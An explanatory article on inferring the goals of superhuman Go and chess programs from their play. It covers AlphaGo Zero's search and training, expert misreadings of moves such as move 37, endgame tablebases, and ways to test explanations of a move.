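# Inferring the goals of superhuman game-playing systems from their play

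## What are these programs trained to do, and what could "goal" mean for them?

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero are computer programs that play Go or chess at a superhuman level, meaning they are reliably stronger than the best human players. Each learned through self-play, by playing games against itself, and its designers know exactly which result the training rewarded. The programs' play is still hard to interpret. Strong players often cannot work out what a move is for, and it takes careful testing to find out whether a finished program's play serves the result its designers had in mind or something that usually goes along with it. Inferring goals from play means trying to answer both questions from the program's moves and, where those are not enough, from its internals.

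Board games suit this inquiry because the rules are short, the moves are on record and nobody disputes who won.

### The rules that matter

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it by surrounding it or the group it belongs to. At the end of the game, every point that a player occupies or surrounds scores 1, and the player with more points wins (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Players call the surrounded area territory. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points.

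The half point in komi rules out ties and makes very narrow wins possible. If Black ends with 184 points on the board and White with 177, komi raises White's score to 184.5, and White wins by half a point, which counts the same as winning by a hundred points.

A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that it cannot escape, or when the opponent resigns. A game can be drawn by agreement, by repetition of the position, or because the player to move has no legal move while their king is not under attack. Tournaments award 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. Captured pieces and the number of moves taken to win do not count toward the result.

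### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind presented in October 2017, consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it a bare picture of the board as input: where each side's stones stand now, where they stood over the previous seven turns, and whose turn it is. There is no input for territory, for the safety of a group or for any other notion a Go teacher would use. From this the network computes two things:

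$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here *s* is the position and *θ* the parameters. The output **p** is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, used to propose moves worth considering. The output *v* is a single number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. Since a Go game can only end in +1 or −1, a *v* of 0.2 means an estimated 60% chance of winning. The original AlphaGo used separate networks, a policy network for the proposals and a value network for the estimate, and the two parts of the joint network are still called by those names.

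The program could simply play the move with the highest probability in **p**. It plays far better when it first looks ahead, which it does by Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that grows a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the present position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way it takes the move *a* with the largest value of

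$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average of the value estimates from earlier simulations that went through this move. *P* is the probability the network gave the move in advance, *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum under the root is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant *c*<sub>puct</sub> sets how much the search explores. *U* is therefore a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability or that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move is tried more often.

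For example, suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position, with *c*<sub>puct</sub> set to 1. Move A has an advance probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has an advance probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average value of 0.20. The bonus for A is 0.5 × 10 / 61, or about 0.08, and the bonus for B is 0.05 × 10 / 5, or 0.10. The totals are 0.18 and 0.30, so between these two the next simulation goes to B. A move that the network rated as unlikely can therefore end up being played, because the search keeps returning to it after its first few simulations turn out well.

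When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search adds the position's value to the average *Q* of every move along the path, raises each of those moves' visit counts by one, and begins the next simulation. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. At full strength, it then plays the move with the most visits, which is usually but not always the one with the highest average value.

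The search makes the program far stronger. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength and the network with search at 5,185. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. A policy is a rule for choosing a move in a given position, so the network alone and the network with search are different policies. Anyone making a claim about the program's goal has to specify which policy they mean.

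### How self-play trains the network

Training starts from random parameters and therefore from random play. The program plays whole games against itself, with the search choosing the moves for both sides. When a game is over, the rules fix the result *z*, which is +1 from the winner's point of view and −1 from the loser's. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the result *z*, and the proportions ***π*** in which the search divided its visits among the possible moves. An optimisation procedure called gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps so as to reduce the loss

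$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the value estimate *v* was far from the actual result. The second is large when the network gave low probability to moves that the search visited often. The third keeps the parameters small, which is a standard way to reduce overfitting. An improved network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games, which provide better targets for the next round. The first full run took about three days and 4.9 million games.

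The formula omits the margin of victory, so a half-point win and a rout both give *z* = +1. It trains the network to predict results accurately and imitate the search closely, but doesn't directly reward winning. Winning matters indirectly, because *z* records who won and because the search concentrates its visits on moves with high estimated results. The loop as a whole raises the probability of winning, which is the sense in which the designers gave the program an objective.

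"Winning" has a precise and slightly artificial meaning here. Silver and colleagues scored self-play games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version of Go scoring. These rules give a definite result even if play stops before the players have settled their boundaries, when the scoring that people use can be undefined. The team used Chinese rules for matches and evaluation games.

### From AlphaGo to KataGo

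AlphaGo, the first program in the line, began from human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. They then trained it further by having it play earlier versions of itself, to adjust it towards "the correct goal of winning games". But the network that only imitated humans worked better inside the search than the one improved by self-play. The team presumed this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. The finished AlphaGo therefore used a network trained to predict human moves to propose its own, and evaluated positions with the help of a second network trained to predict the winner. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version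 beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

Unlike earlier versions of AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's account for general readers, that after three days of self-play the program won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero was superhuman but not perfect, and it lost 11 of its 100 games against Master.

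AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Chess has draws, so AlphaZero was trained to maximise the expected outcome of a game, scored as −1, 0 or +1, instead of the probability of winning (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The loss function stayed the same. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

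Others have built open-source versions of these systems. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes Leela Chess Zero as an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero. KataGo, Wu's Go program, needed 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors to surpass a replication by Facebook that had used 2,000. Its network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board, and its search gives some weight to the score as well as to winning. Wu published the code and the trained networks, so anyone can study how KataGo works internally, and much of what researchers know about the internal workings of superhuman Go programs comes from studying it.

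### Three things that "goal" can mean

Suppose someone watches AlphaZero make a move and asks what the program is trying to do. Schut and colleagues discuss a position in which AlphaZero, playing White, moves its queen to c1 on move 37 (written 37.Qc1). The move captures nothing and gives no check, and c1 is on White's own back row. A grandmaster chose a different move in the same position.

One possible answer is the training objective, the quantity that the designers trained the program to increase. For AlphaZero this is the expected result, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This answer is correct but nearly useless, because it holds for every move AlphaZero has made and would have held for the grandmaster's move if AlphaZero had picked that one. It therefore cannot explain why the queen went to c1 and not somewhere else.

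A program's "goal" could also mean its effective objective, the one that best explains what the trained program does, including in situations unlike its training. We would expect this to match the training objective, and in ordinary play it may well do so, but the match has to be shown with evidence because training corrected the network only on positions that arose in self-play. Two networks could estimate results equally well on all of those positions, one by tracking what decides games and the other by tracking something that merely accompanied victory, and the loss function would not distinguish between them.

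AlphaGo Zero's training history shows how loosely the training objective constrains play at any given moment. Silver and colleagues published self-play games from several stages of the first run. After three hours, the program greedily tried to capture stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its play showed the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups alive, and at 70 hours it produced a balanced, complicated game that White won by half a point. The loss function was the same throughout. The three-hour program may have had a different effective objective, capturing stones, or it may have had the same objective and a very poor idea of what leads to winning. We cannot choose between these descriptions from the games alone, and the same problem remains when the program plays well.

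The obvious candidate for the goal behind 37.Qc1 is the expected result. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero is indifferent to how fast it wins, which is unsurprising because a win in 20 moves and a win in 80 both count +1 in training. A human spectator may well assume that it aims to win as quickly as possible, since that goal would also fit a great many strong chess moves. Schut and colleagues also show AlphaZero forcing a draw with a pawn move to g4. A player that pursued checkmate whatever the risk would avoid that move, but a player that maximises the expected result should take a certain 0 whenever every alternative averages less than 0. Both observations agree with the training objective, but they come from fairly normal chess positions, and the definition of an effective objective also covers abnormal ones.

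The spectator was most likely asking what the queen was going to do on c1, which neither of these answers covers. The question is about an intermediate aim, one that matters because it helps the player win, such as isolating a group of stones in Go or restricting a king in chess. Schut and colleagues similarly distinguish the fixed terminal goal from instrumental goals, which vary with the position. A queen might go to c1 to guard a pawn, to make room for a rook, to start a transfer to the other side of the board, or to cover a square that will matter ten moves later. Schut and colleagues explain 37.Qc1 by the plan it belongs to. Only an explanation at this level could show why AlphaZero and the grandmaster chose differently, since both would want to win.

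However, any plan in words comes from people. AlphaZero outputs a move, and its search leaves behind visit counts, averages and probabilities. Partly for this reason, Schut and colleagues later looked for chess concepts inside the network. In their paper on the original AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues printed such numbers for a single move from an informal game against Fan Hui: the value network's estimates for the leading candidates, the averages from the search, the policy network's probabilities, the share of simulations each move received, and the line of play that the search visited most. Fan Hui did not play the reply that this line predicted, but in his commentary after the game he preferred it to his own.

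So the record showed the moves the search predicted, including a reply that a professional came to think better than the one he had played, but it did not show the purpose of the move. A sequence of predicted moves is compatible with several purposes, and a winning percentage is compatible with nearly all of them. The designers wrote the training objective in one line of algebra, but someone who has read it may still be unable to explain why the queen is on c1. They may also be wrong about the objective that the play as a whole serves, because in ordinary games winning and the things that usually accompany it rarely occur separately.

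## How have expert players described the play, and where did they misread it?

Professional players were the first to try to explain the purpose of these programs' moves. Although they knew more about Go and chess than almost anyone, some of them mistook good moves for errors, and in one famous story a world champion saw deep intelligence in a move that was probably caused by a software fault.

### Move 37

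The best-known case is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press a stone towards the edge before that stone can build influence over the centre. They normally play it on the fourth line, because on the fifth it invites the opponent to take territory along the fourth, which is conventionally considered too much to give away.

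Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that move 37 had really surprised him. Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, called it strange but beautiful. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some observers thought it must be a glitch, and Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Korean newspaper looking back ten years later, says that people at first thought AlphaGo had made a mistake. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player repeated a rumour that Chinese professionals had laughed at a move, but wasn't sure it was this one. The familiar story that experts took move 37 for an error has some support, but it is mostly second-hand.

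Within hours, Kierulf (2016) offered an explanation in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, pointing to two earlier oddities in the same game. At move 13 AlphaGo had left the bottom of the board to play at the top, where professionals would have extended at the bottom first. At move 15 it had made a small threat that players usually save for much later. On Kierulf's account, the shoulder hit made both moves work, and Black even ended up with 10 points of territory in the area. That is a sensible description of how the stones came to fit together, but it doesn't show that the program was planning anything like the shoulder hit at move 15, because stones that end up working well together look planned even if they weren't.

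Kyunghyang Shinmun says the move later turned out to have decided the game, but experts at the time didn't describe it that way. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game, then lost ground through a few loose moves. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, who blamed mistakes Lee made when he was short of time. Lee himself said he never felt he was leading, according to *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (American Go E-Journal, 2016).

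AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, which would have made one other exchange first and then played move 37. This is good evidence that the move was sound, since KataGo is a separate program that learned through self-play. But it isn't evidence that the move won the game, and it doesn't show what the move was for.

### What the 1 in 10,000 figure measures

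After the match, Google announced that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The number came from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned to predict human moves. Chris Maddison, one of the researchers behind AlphaGo, explains in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the search starts from these human-like preferences but can override them. The figure is therefore an estimate of how likely a strong human was to play the move, not of how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it after searching.

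One of the programmers, who had looked in the program's files, gave Redmond much the same account. He said the move was at the edge of the search, and the analysis of variations then promoted it to first choice. The bonus term in AlphaGo Zero's search formula illustrates how this can happen, although the 2016 program differed in its details. With the exploration constant set to 1, an untried move with an advance probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.01 after 10,000 simulations and 0.1 after a million, so the search tries such a move late, if at all.

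The low probability counted against the move, and nothing in the search rewarded surprise, so the program did not choose the move because humans were unlikely to play it. Google also gave the same 1 in 10,000 figure for Lee's move 78 in game 4, which he won, so a human did find a move that the network rated just as unlikely.

Lee concluded that AlphaGo was creative. He said he had thought it was merely a machine based on probability calculation until he saw move 37. That calculation produced the move, so while his remark may be fair praise for the result, it shouldn't be taken to mean that some other process was at work.

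### Strange, alien and from another dimension

In 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten the world champion Ke Jie, DeepMind released 55 games that the program had played against itself. Players repeatedly called them amazing, strange and alien. The Chinese professional Shi Yue said they were how he imagined games from far in the future. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* explains that a version older than AlphaGo Zero played these games. The remarks are easy to attribute to Zero by mistake, because the article reported them in the week DeepMind announced Zero, under a subheading about the "new self-taught" program. The older version had started from human games, so a program that began by imitating people could still strike professionals as alien.

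Redmond spent months on the 55 games and published a video commentary on one each week. He told Nextgov that the hard part was to "attach stories" to the moves, because stories are how people learn and discuss Go. Many players gave up on the openings. Redmond didn't assume that every puzzling move was brilliant. He suspected that people might still respond better than AlphaGo in some long-studied corner sequences, called joseki, but he couldn't tell from the games because both copies of the program seemed to avoid those sequences.

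Will Lockhart, who co-directed a documentary about Go, noticed that AlphaGo's character appeared to change with its opponent. It seemed to march inevitably towards victory against Ke Jie, but its games against itself looked more like people fighting with swords on a tightrope. Nextgov reported that the program playing itself was the one that had just beaten the champions. A commentator who sees calm confidence in the first set of games and recklessness in the second is therefore describing, at least in part, how much trouble the opponent could cause.

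DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo*, from April 2017, discusses a game in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line from the edge. Go players have a saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory and the second brings only defeat. The six stones gained AlphaGo only 4 points of territory and made White stronger. According to the post, AlphaGo judged it worthwhile to keep White's stones separated, and then slowly wore down White's influence from above and below until it had a winning advantage.

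This is a plausible claim about an intermediate aim. Unlike most commentators, DeepMind could look at the search record. But the post cites no win-rate estimates for the alternatives and no predicted line of play, so readers can't check whether the separation made the difference. White's stones were separated and AlphaGo won, but both would also be true if the stones had served some other purpose and the separation had been a side effect.

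At the end of 2017, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and a strong chess player, told a conference in California that AlphaZero plays chess neither like a human nor like a program but "in a third, almost alien, way". MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero's "Alien" Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI* reports his examples. In one game the program offered a bishop and a queen to exploit a positional advantage, and in another it moved its queen to the corner of the board, which had a surprising positional value. Hassabis speculated that AlphaZero benefits from not following the usual habit of assigning values to pieces and trying to minimise losses. He called this play alien, but explained it with an idea that any club player knows, that a good position can be worth more than material. It seemed strange to him how much material AlphaZero would give up for position.

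### Sadler and Regan on AlphaZero's recurring aims

Matthew Sadler, a chess grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer*, looking for recurring patterns. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* summarises their findings. AlphaZero gathers its pieces around the enemy king. It makes its own pieces as active and mobile as possible and restricts the opponent's. It values material less than players normally do, and sacrifices pieces early for gains that come much later.

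Sadler also said that AlphaZero plays with a "very human sense of consistent purpose", and compared studying its games to finding the secret notebooks of a great player of the past. Hassabis called the same program "alien". Their descriptions probably differ because Hassabis picked out single moves that broke expectations, while Sadler was describing what thousands of games had in common.

Sadler and Regan's approach has a clear advantage over commentary on a single move, because a commentator can nearly always find a purpose that fits one game. A tendency that recurs in many kinds of position is harder to invent, and Sadler says AlphaZero's style shows across a very wide range of positions and openings. Much of that style can also be measured, including how many squares each side's pieces can reach, how early AlphaZero is behind in material, and how often it wins anyway.

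A player that cares only about the result would still restrict the enemy king if doing so usually wins, so AlphaZero's play doesn't show that it values mobility or king attacks for their own sake. Sadler's word "purpose" fits either explanation, and we can't tell which is right from games in which the attack succeeded.

### Explaining one move for several hours

Fan Hui's commentary in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* shows in unusual detail how people fit an explanation to play after the fact. Fan went through a game the program played against itself, with help from two world champions, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. He could also consult AlphaGo's estimates of who would win.

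At move 34, White ignored a point that players learn to treat as urgent and invaded elsewhere. Fan wondered whether AlphaGo had failed to understand the point's importance. He then tried letting Black take it, found that Black profited less than it seemed, and concluded that AlphaGo had given them a new perspective. Zhou still insisted that he would have played the ordinary move.

Around move 83, the two champions thought White was so far ahead that they called the game totally one-sided. AlphaGo gave White only a 51.5% chance of winning. By move 106 it gave Black a 56% chance, but around move 140 it favored White again, and Black eventually resigned. AlphaGo's estimates could be wrong too, but it used them to choose its moves, and they show a close game in which the lead changed twice. Someone who had only the moves and the final result would have judged the champions' reading correct.

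The hardest move to explain was White's 136th, which seemed to give away points. The three men worked on it for hours. They decided that it prepared a way for White to link its stones on the left and right, and that without it Black would come out with more points. Then Zhou saw that Black could play a forcing move that broke the link and left three white stones dead, so the explanation failed. After more work they found that White might be able to accept losing the three stones, because dead stones can still leave threats, and these would bring White enough profit in the centre.

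They continued to regard the move as good throughout, but their reason changed. Anyone who had stopped reading an hour earlier would have had a clear, well-argued account of White's purpose that depended on a link Black could break. Fan openly acknowledges this and the limits of the whole exercise. He calls White's move 126 a mistake and says he can't be sure that two of the game's most creative moves are good.

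### Deep Blue and the random move

Players can also make the opposite error and see deep intent in a move that had none. The usual example is Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue relied on a large body of rules that strong human players had helped write, and was not a self-taught network.

Kasparov won the first game. Shortly before the end, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a rook move that puzzled him. Murray Campbell, one of its developers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that a bug had made it play a random move. He said Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to a completely different and very bad one. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic behind the move.

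The evidence for the bug is strong, even 17 years later, because it comes from someone who helped build the machine. Kasparov's reading of the move is much less certain, since Campbell was repeating what he had heard. The well-known claim that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence is an argument by the writer Nate Silver. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston relays it but adds that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play. The further claim that the bug cost Kasparov the match is a guess.

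Retellings also mix up two games. Kasparov suspected foul play in the second game, which he lost, and in particular in Deep Blue's 36th move, the "hand of god" move that ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* discusses. TIME suggests that the random move may have convinced him that IBM had cheated, but Campbell places that move at the end of game 1.

If Campbell is right, analyzing the position could not have produced the correct explanation, because the cause was a fault in the program. Strong players are very good at finding reasons for moves, and Kasparov's team had only a list of moves to work from, while Campbell's team could look for the fault in the program itself.

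### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

By 2026 professionals had trained with such programs for years and had far more practice at reading them. In July Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He played Black with a handicap of two stones already on the board, a head start worth roughly 18 points. Shin had five hours, while KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during his turns.

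In Game 1, on 17 July, he hadn't expected the third move at all. It was KataGo's second, because White starts in a handicap game. He told reporters afterwards that all his preparation had come to nothing and that he had felt like asking to start again. Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that he made no errors in the opening but gradually lost his advantage. At move 90 he made a slight mistake, which KataGo exploited on the next move. He then had to try to kill a group of white stones in the centre, failed, and lost a large group of his own. In the interview he described how the third move affected his composure but didn't suggest what it was for.

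Shin won the second game two days later by 4.5 points. KataGo opened with a long, intricate corner sequence in which a single mistake can be ruinous, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. That settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He had said beforehand that he would avoid fighting as much as possible, and for most of the game he did. But at move 102 he cut a large white group in two and won the fight that followed. He said he had checked the clock first and wouldn't have cut if he had been short of time.

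In the third game KataGo played the corners differently. Shin focused on territory and won by 11.5 points, and his chance of winning, as estimated by analysis software, never fell below 95%. According to The Korea Times, he had spent months studying KataGo before the match. In practice games he had beaten it with three stones but never with two, and after winning the series 2–1 he said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently at that handicap.

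Newspapers attributed goals to KataGo. Korea JoongAng Daily likened game 2 to a horror film in which an unyielding force was single-mindedly bent on catching Shin, and Yangcheng Evening News called the program a ruthless perfectionist that tries to win by as much as possible. The second description is partly right, since KataGo's search gives some weight to the score. But the apparent pursuit doesn't require a special motive. When a stronger player starts 18 points behind, the weaker player's small errors tend to shrink the gap, which looks like a chase. Shin, by contrast, had the impression that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind.

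His recovery also shows that a player doesn't need to understand a program's aims to play well against it. He had to know which replies to expect in a 50-move sequence and which fights he could risk. A player can learn both from long practice with the program without knowing why it prefers one opening move to another.

### What would make a reading testable

In many of these episodes, a move first looks like an error. Then the program wins or turns out to rate the move highly, observers recast the move as a stroke of genius, and someone works out what it was for. The problem is that this reinterpretation depends heavily on the result. In game 5 of the 2016 match, Redmond said AlphaGo's 48th move looked like a mistake. AlphaGo won, and Hassabis wrote that the move looked like a mistake "but could have been a creative and effective new move". His caution is understandable after move 37, but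 nothing in the rest of the game could contradict a comment that allows for both possibilities.

When a program nearly always wins, a win is poor evidence that any single move was sound, even though it will feel like vindication. Suppose the program wins 97% of its games after an odd move that was sound, and 93% after one that slightly weakened its position. Someone who thought the two kinds of move equally likely and then saw the program win should raise the probability that the move was sound from 50% to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.93), or about 51%.

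It is easier to check whether a move was good, at least approximately, by using a strong program that had no part in the game. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a post written during the Lee Sedol match, notes that chess programs have found many errors in classic game commentaries. Now that anyone can run KataGo, Go commentary can be checked the same way. Redmond's suspicion about joseki, which he couldn't settle from the 55 games, would be simple to examine by setting up the sequence on the board, letting the program continue from there, and comparing its replies with those that people have worked out.

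A sound move can have several purposes, so a claim about purpose must also predict what the program would do in different positions. DeepMind's account of the six stones on the second line, for example, is that AlphaGo played them to keep White's stones separated. If that is right, the program should no longer favor the second line in a similar position where White's stones are already connched or where separating them would do no harm. If it plays there anyway, the account is wrong or at least incomplete. And if White offers something in return for cutting off the six stones, AlphaGo should accept only if it gains a lot. Commentators can write down such predictions before they run the program, which also stops them from adjusting the purpose to fit the outcome.

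Fan, Gu and Zhou came closest to this standard. They first explained move 136 by saying that a particular group of stones would connect. That claim was specific enough for Zhou to refute, unlike a comment such as "AlphaGo displays its genius here."

Another way to test whether a bizarre move was intentional is to give the program the same position again, with the same time to think. A move that belongs to a plan should usually reappear, whereas Deep Blue's random move probably wouldn't have. A consistent mistake would also reappear, so this test has to be combined with a check on whether the move was good.

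Testing Sadler and Regan's broader claims calls for a comparison with another strong engine, since most strong players attack kings and activate their pieces to some degree. One could give AlphaZero and the other engine the same positions and count how often each restricts the enemy king. The most informative positions would be those where restricting the king looks attractive but slightly lowers the expected result. A program that attacks only as a means of winning should avoid restricting the king there. Such positions are uncommon in ordinary games between strong players, so a commentator will usually have to construct them.

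## Why does the play look alien even when the goal is known?

An endgame tablebase is a file that holds the correct result for every possible chess position with a given handful of pieces. Its moves are never wrong, so commentators can be certain that a puzzling move is good, which they never could with AlphaGo or AlphaZero. The goal is also known, because the tablebase's programmers chose exactly which quantity it should count. Masters still can't explain many of its moves, so doubt about the goal can't be the only reason superhuman play looks strange.

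### Perfect moves that nobody can explain

A program builds a tablebase backwards from the end of the game. It first lists every position in which White has already given checkmate. It then finds the positions where White can mate on the next move, then those where Black cannot prevent this, and so on until it finds no more. The program labels each winning position with the number of moves White still needs to mate if White plays the fastest win and Black holds out as long as possible. To choose a move for White, it looks up the positions that the legal moves lead to and picks the win with the lowest number, without using a neural network or making any estimates.

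Such tables have overturned human theory. Players used to think that two bishops could not usually beat a knight. In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built the table for that ending and showed that the bishops usually win, if one ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

A position that Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found in 2005 shows what perfect play looks like. White has two rooks and a knight against two rooks, takes a rook on move 290, and mates six moves later. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé published all the moves in his online chess diary, on the page *Rook handling* (2005), with an exclamation mark wherever only one move wins. Fifteen of White's first 20 moves have one. At move 98 White moves the king one square, from f8 to g8. The move captures nothing and gives no check, but no other move wins. Krabbé called it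 utterly mysterious. For about 260 moves he could see no progress, and then Black's position suddenly collapsed.

According to the table, only the king move lets White force a win, and after it White is 192 moves away from capturing the rook. That fully justifies the move, but it doesn't help a player understand what the king is doing on g8. Advice such as "drive the enemy king to the edge" helps because it applies to a huge number of positions. The table treats each position separately, and nothing in its construction guarantees that the winning moves share a pattern short enough to put into words.

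People may have missed a pattern. Krabbé suggested a simple test of whether anyone could see one, using an even longer win with seven pieces. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* dates its discovery to 2012 and gives its length as 549 moves. Krabbé picked five positions, 100 moves apart, and asked whether it shouldn't at least be possible to put them in the right order. To him all five looked equally far from a win, and Black seemed freer after 400 moves than after 200. If White's moves followed a plan of a kind people recognise, a strong player ought to do better than Krabbé did.

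### Two objectives and the same 205 moves

Even "win as fast as possible" can mean more than one thing. *Deepest Chess Win Revisited* (Haworth, 2000) describes two tables that Thompson computed for the ending of rook and knight against two knights. One gives the number of moves to checkmate, and the other gives the number to conversion, the point at which the game turns into a simpler ending that is still won. From one starting position, the published line that targets conversion reaches it in 243 moves and mates three moves later, for a total of 246. When both sides consider only the moves to mate, the win from the same position takes 262 moves, because Black can choose a line that converts sooner but holds out longer afterwards.

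The two lines are identical through White's 205th move, so someone could have watched 205 perfect moves and still not known which objective the table was built for.

Near the end of the shorter line, White takes a knight on move 243, although a rook check would have forced mate one move sooner. The capture looks like a slip if White is aiming for the quickest mate, but it is the right move for the quickest conversion. Bourzutschky warned that his own tables could produce "bizarre moves" for the same reason.

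Perfect play can also look ordinary. Most players believe that chess is a draw from the starting position. If they are right, every move that keeps the draw is perfect, and two cautious club players who swap pieces and agree to a draw may have played a game without error. The long wins are so strange partly because researchers looked for extremes. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) presents the 262-move win as one position out of nearly 18 billion, and notes that in most cases the slightest inaccuracy leads to an immediate draw. An average position from the same table would probably look much more ordinary.

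Self-taught programs should be easier to understand than tablebases. AlphaZero cannot store every position, so it has to use the same parameters for all of them, and what it learns from one position must carry over to others. We should therefore expect its play to be more regular than a tablebase's. Its play still looks strange for several reasons, which need different kinds of explanation.

### Calculation

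Some moves look absurd only because their purpose becomes clear a few moves later. In a 2005 game between Viswanathan Anand and Rustam Kasimdzhanov, a white pawn attacked a black knight. Kasimdzhanov retreated the knight and lost. A reader of Krabbé's diary ran the position through a computer, which instead moved the knight deeper into White's territory, to h2, where either white rook could take it. The move works because the knight now attacks White's queen. If a rook takes the knight, Black takes a bishop in return, and if the queen moves away, the knight retreats to safety.

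This kind of strangeness disappears once someone has shown the line. Anand said at his press conference that he had seen the knight move during the game. Calculation also explains at least part of Move 37, which AlphaGo chose only after searching.

Things that people find easy can be hard for programs. In Go, a ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a few stones and the other keeps extending them, repeating the same pattern diagonally across the board. Beginners learn it in their first lessons. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in its training than they had expected. According to The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*, a human novice sees the repetition and extrapolates, whereas the program had to learn by trying moves semi-randomly. This is a journalist's explanation, not an experimental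 result, but it would account for the delay. It also gives a reason to expect that the moves that are simple for the program will differ from those that are simple for us.

### Judging the whole position

People manage a complicated board by dividing it up. A Go player considers one corner, decides whether a group is safe, and remembers that certain points are urgent. Chess programs before AlphaZero worked similarly. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) says that these programs scored a position by criteria people had written down, such as the value of a knight in pawns and the benefit of a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns in the way).

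A rule of this kind holds only on average. A rook on an open file is usually well placed, but if it has nothing to attack, the bonus for it is misleading. AlphaZero's network computes a single estimate from the entire position, so a rook on an open file can add a lot to that estimate in one game and almost nothing in another.

A likely example from Go is move 34 of the game that Fan Hui studied, where AlphaGo ignored a point that players learn to treat as urgent. The rule was reasonable, but this position seems to have been an exception. The example doesn't show how AlphaGo chose the move, since searching the urgent point and finding little profit there would have led to the same choice.

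### Convention

Go players learn joseki, the standard corner sequences, from books and teachers. AlphaGo Zero had neither, and Silver and colleagues tracked which corner sequence it played most often during training. At 10 hours, it most often played a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a sequence also common among professionals, in which a player enters the opponent's corner on the point three lines from each edge. Later it found a new variation of this sequence and played that more often.

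A professional who meets the new variation has no name for it and no memory of a teacher explaining it. That alone can make a move feel foreign even when its purpose is ordinary, such as living in a corner. But the system's lack of human teaching can't be the main cause in every case, because the AlphaGo version that played the 55 "alien" games had started from human games.

### Familiar ideas with different weights

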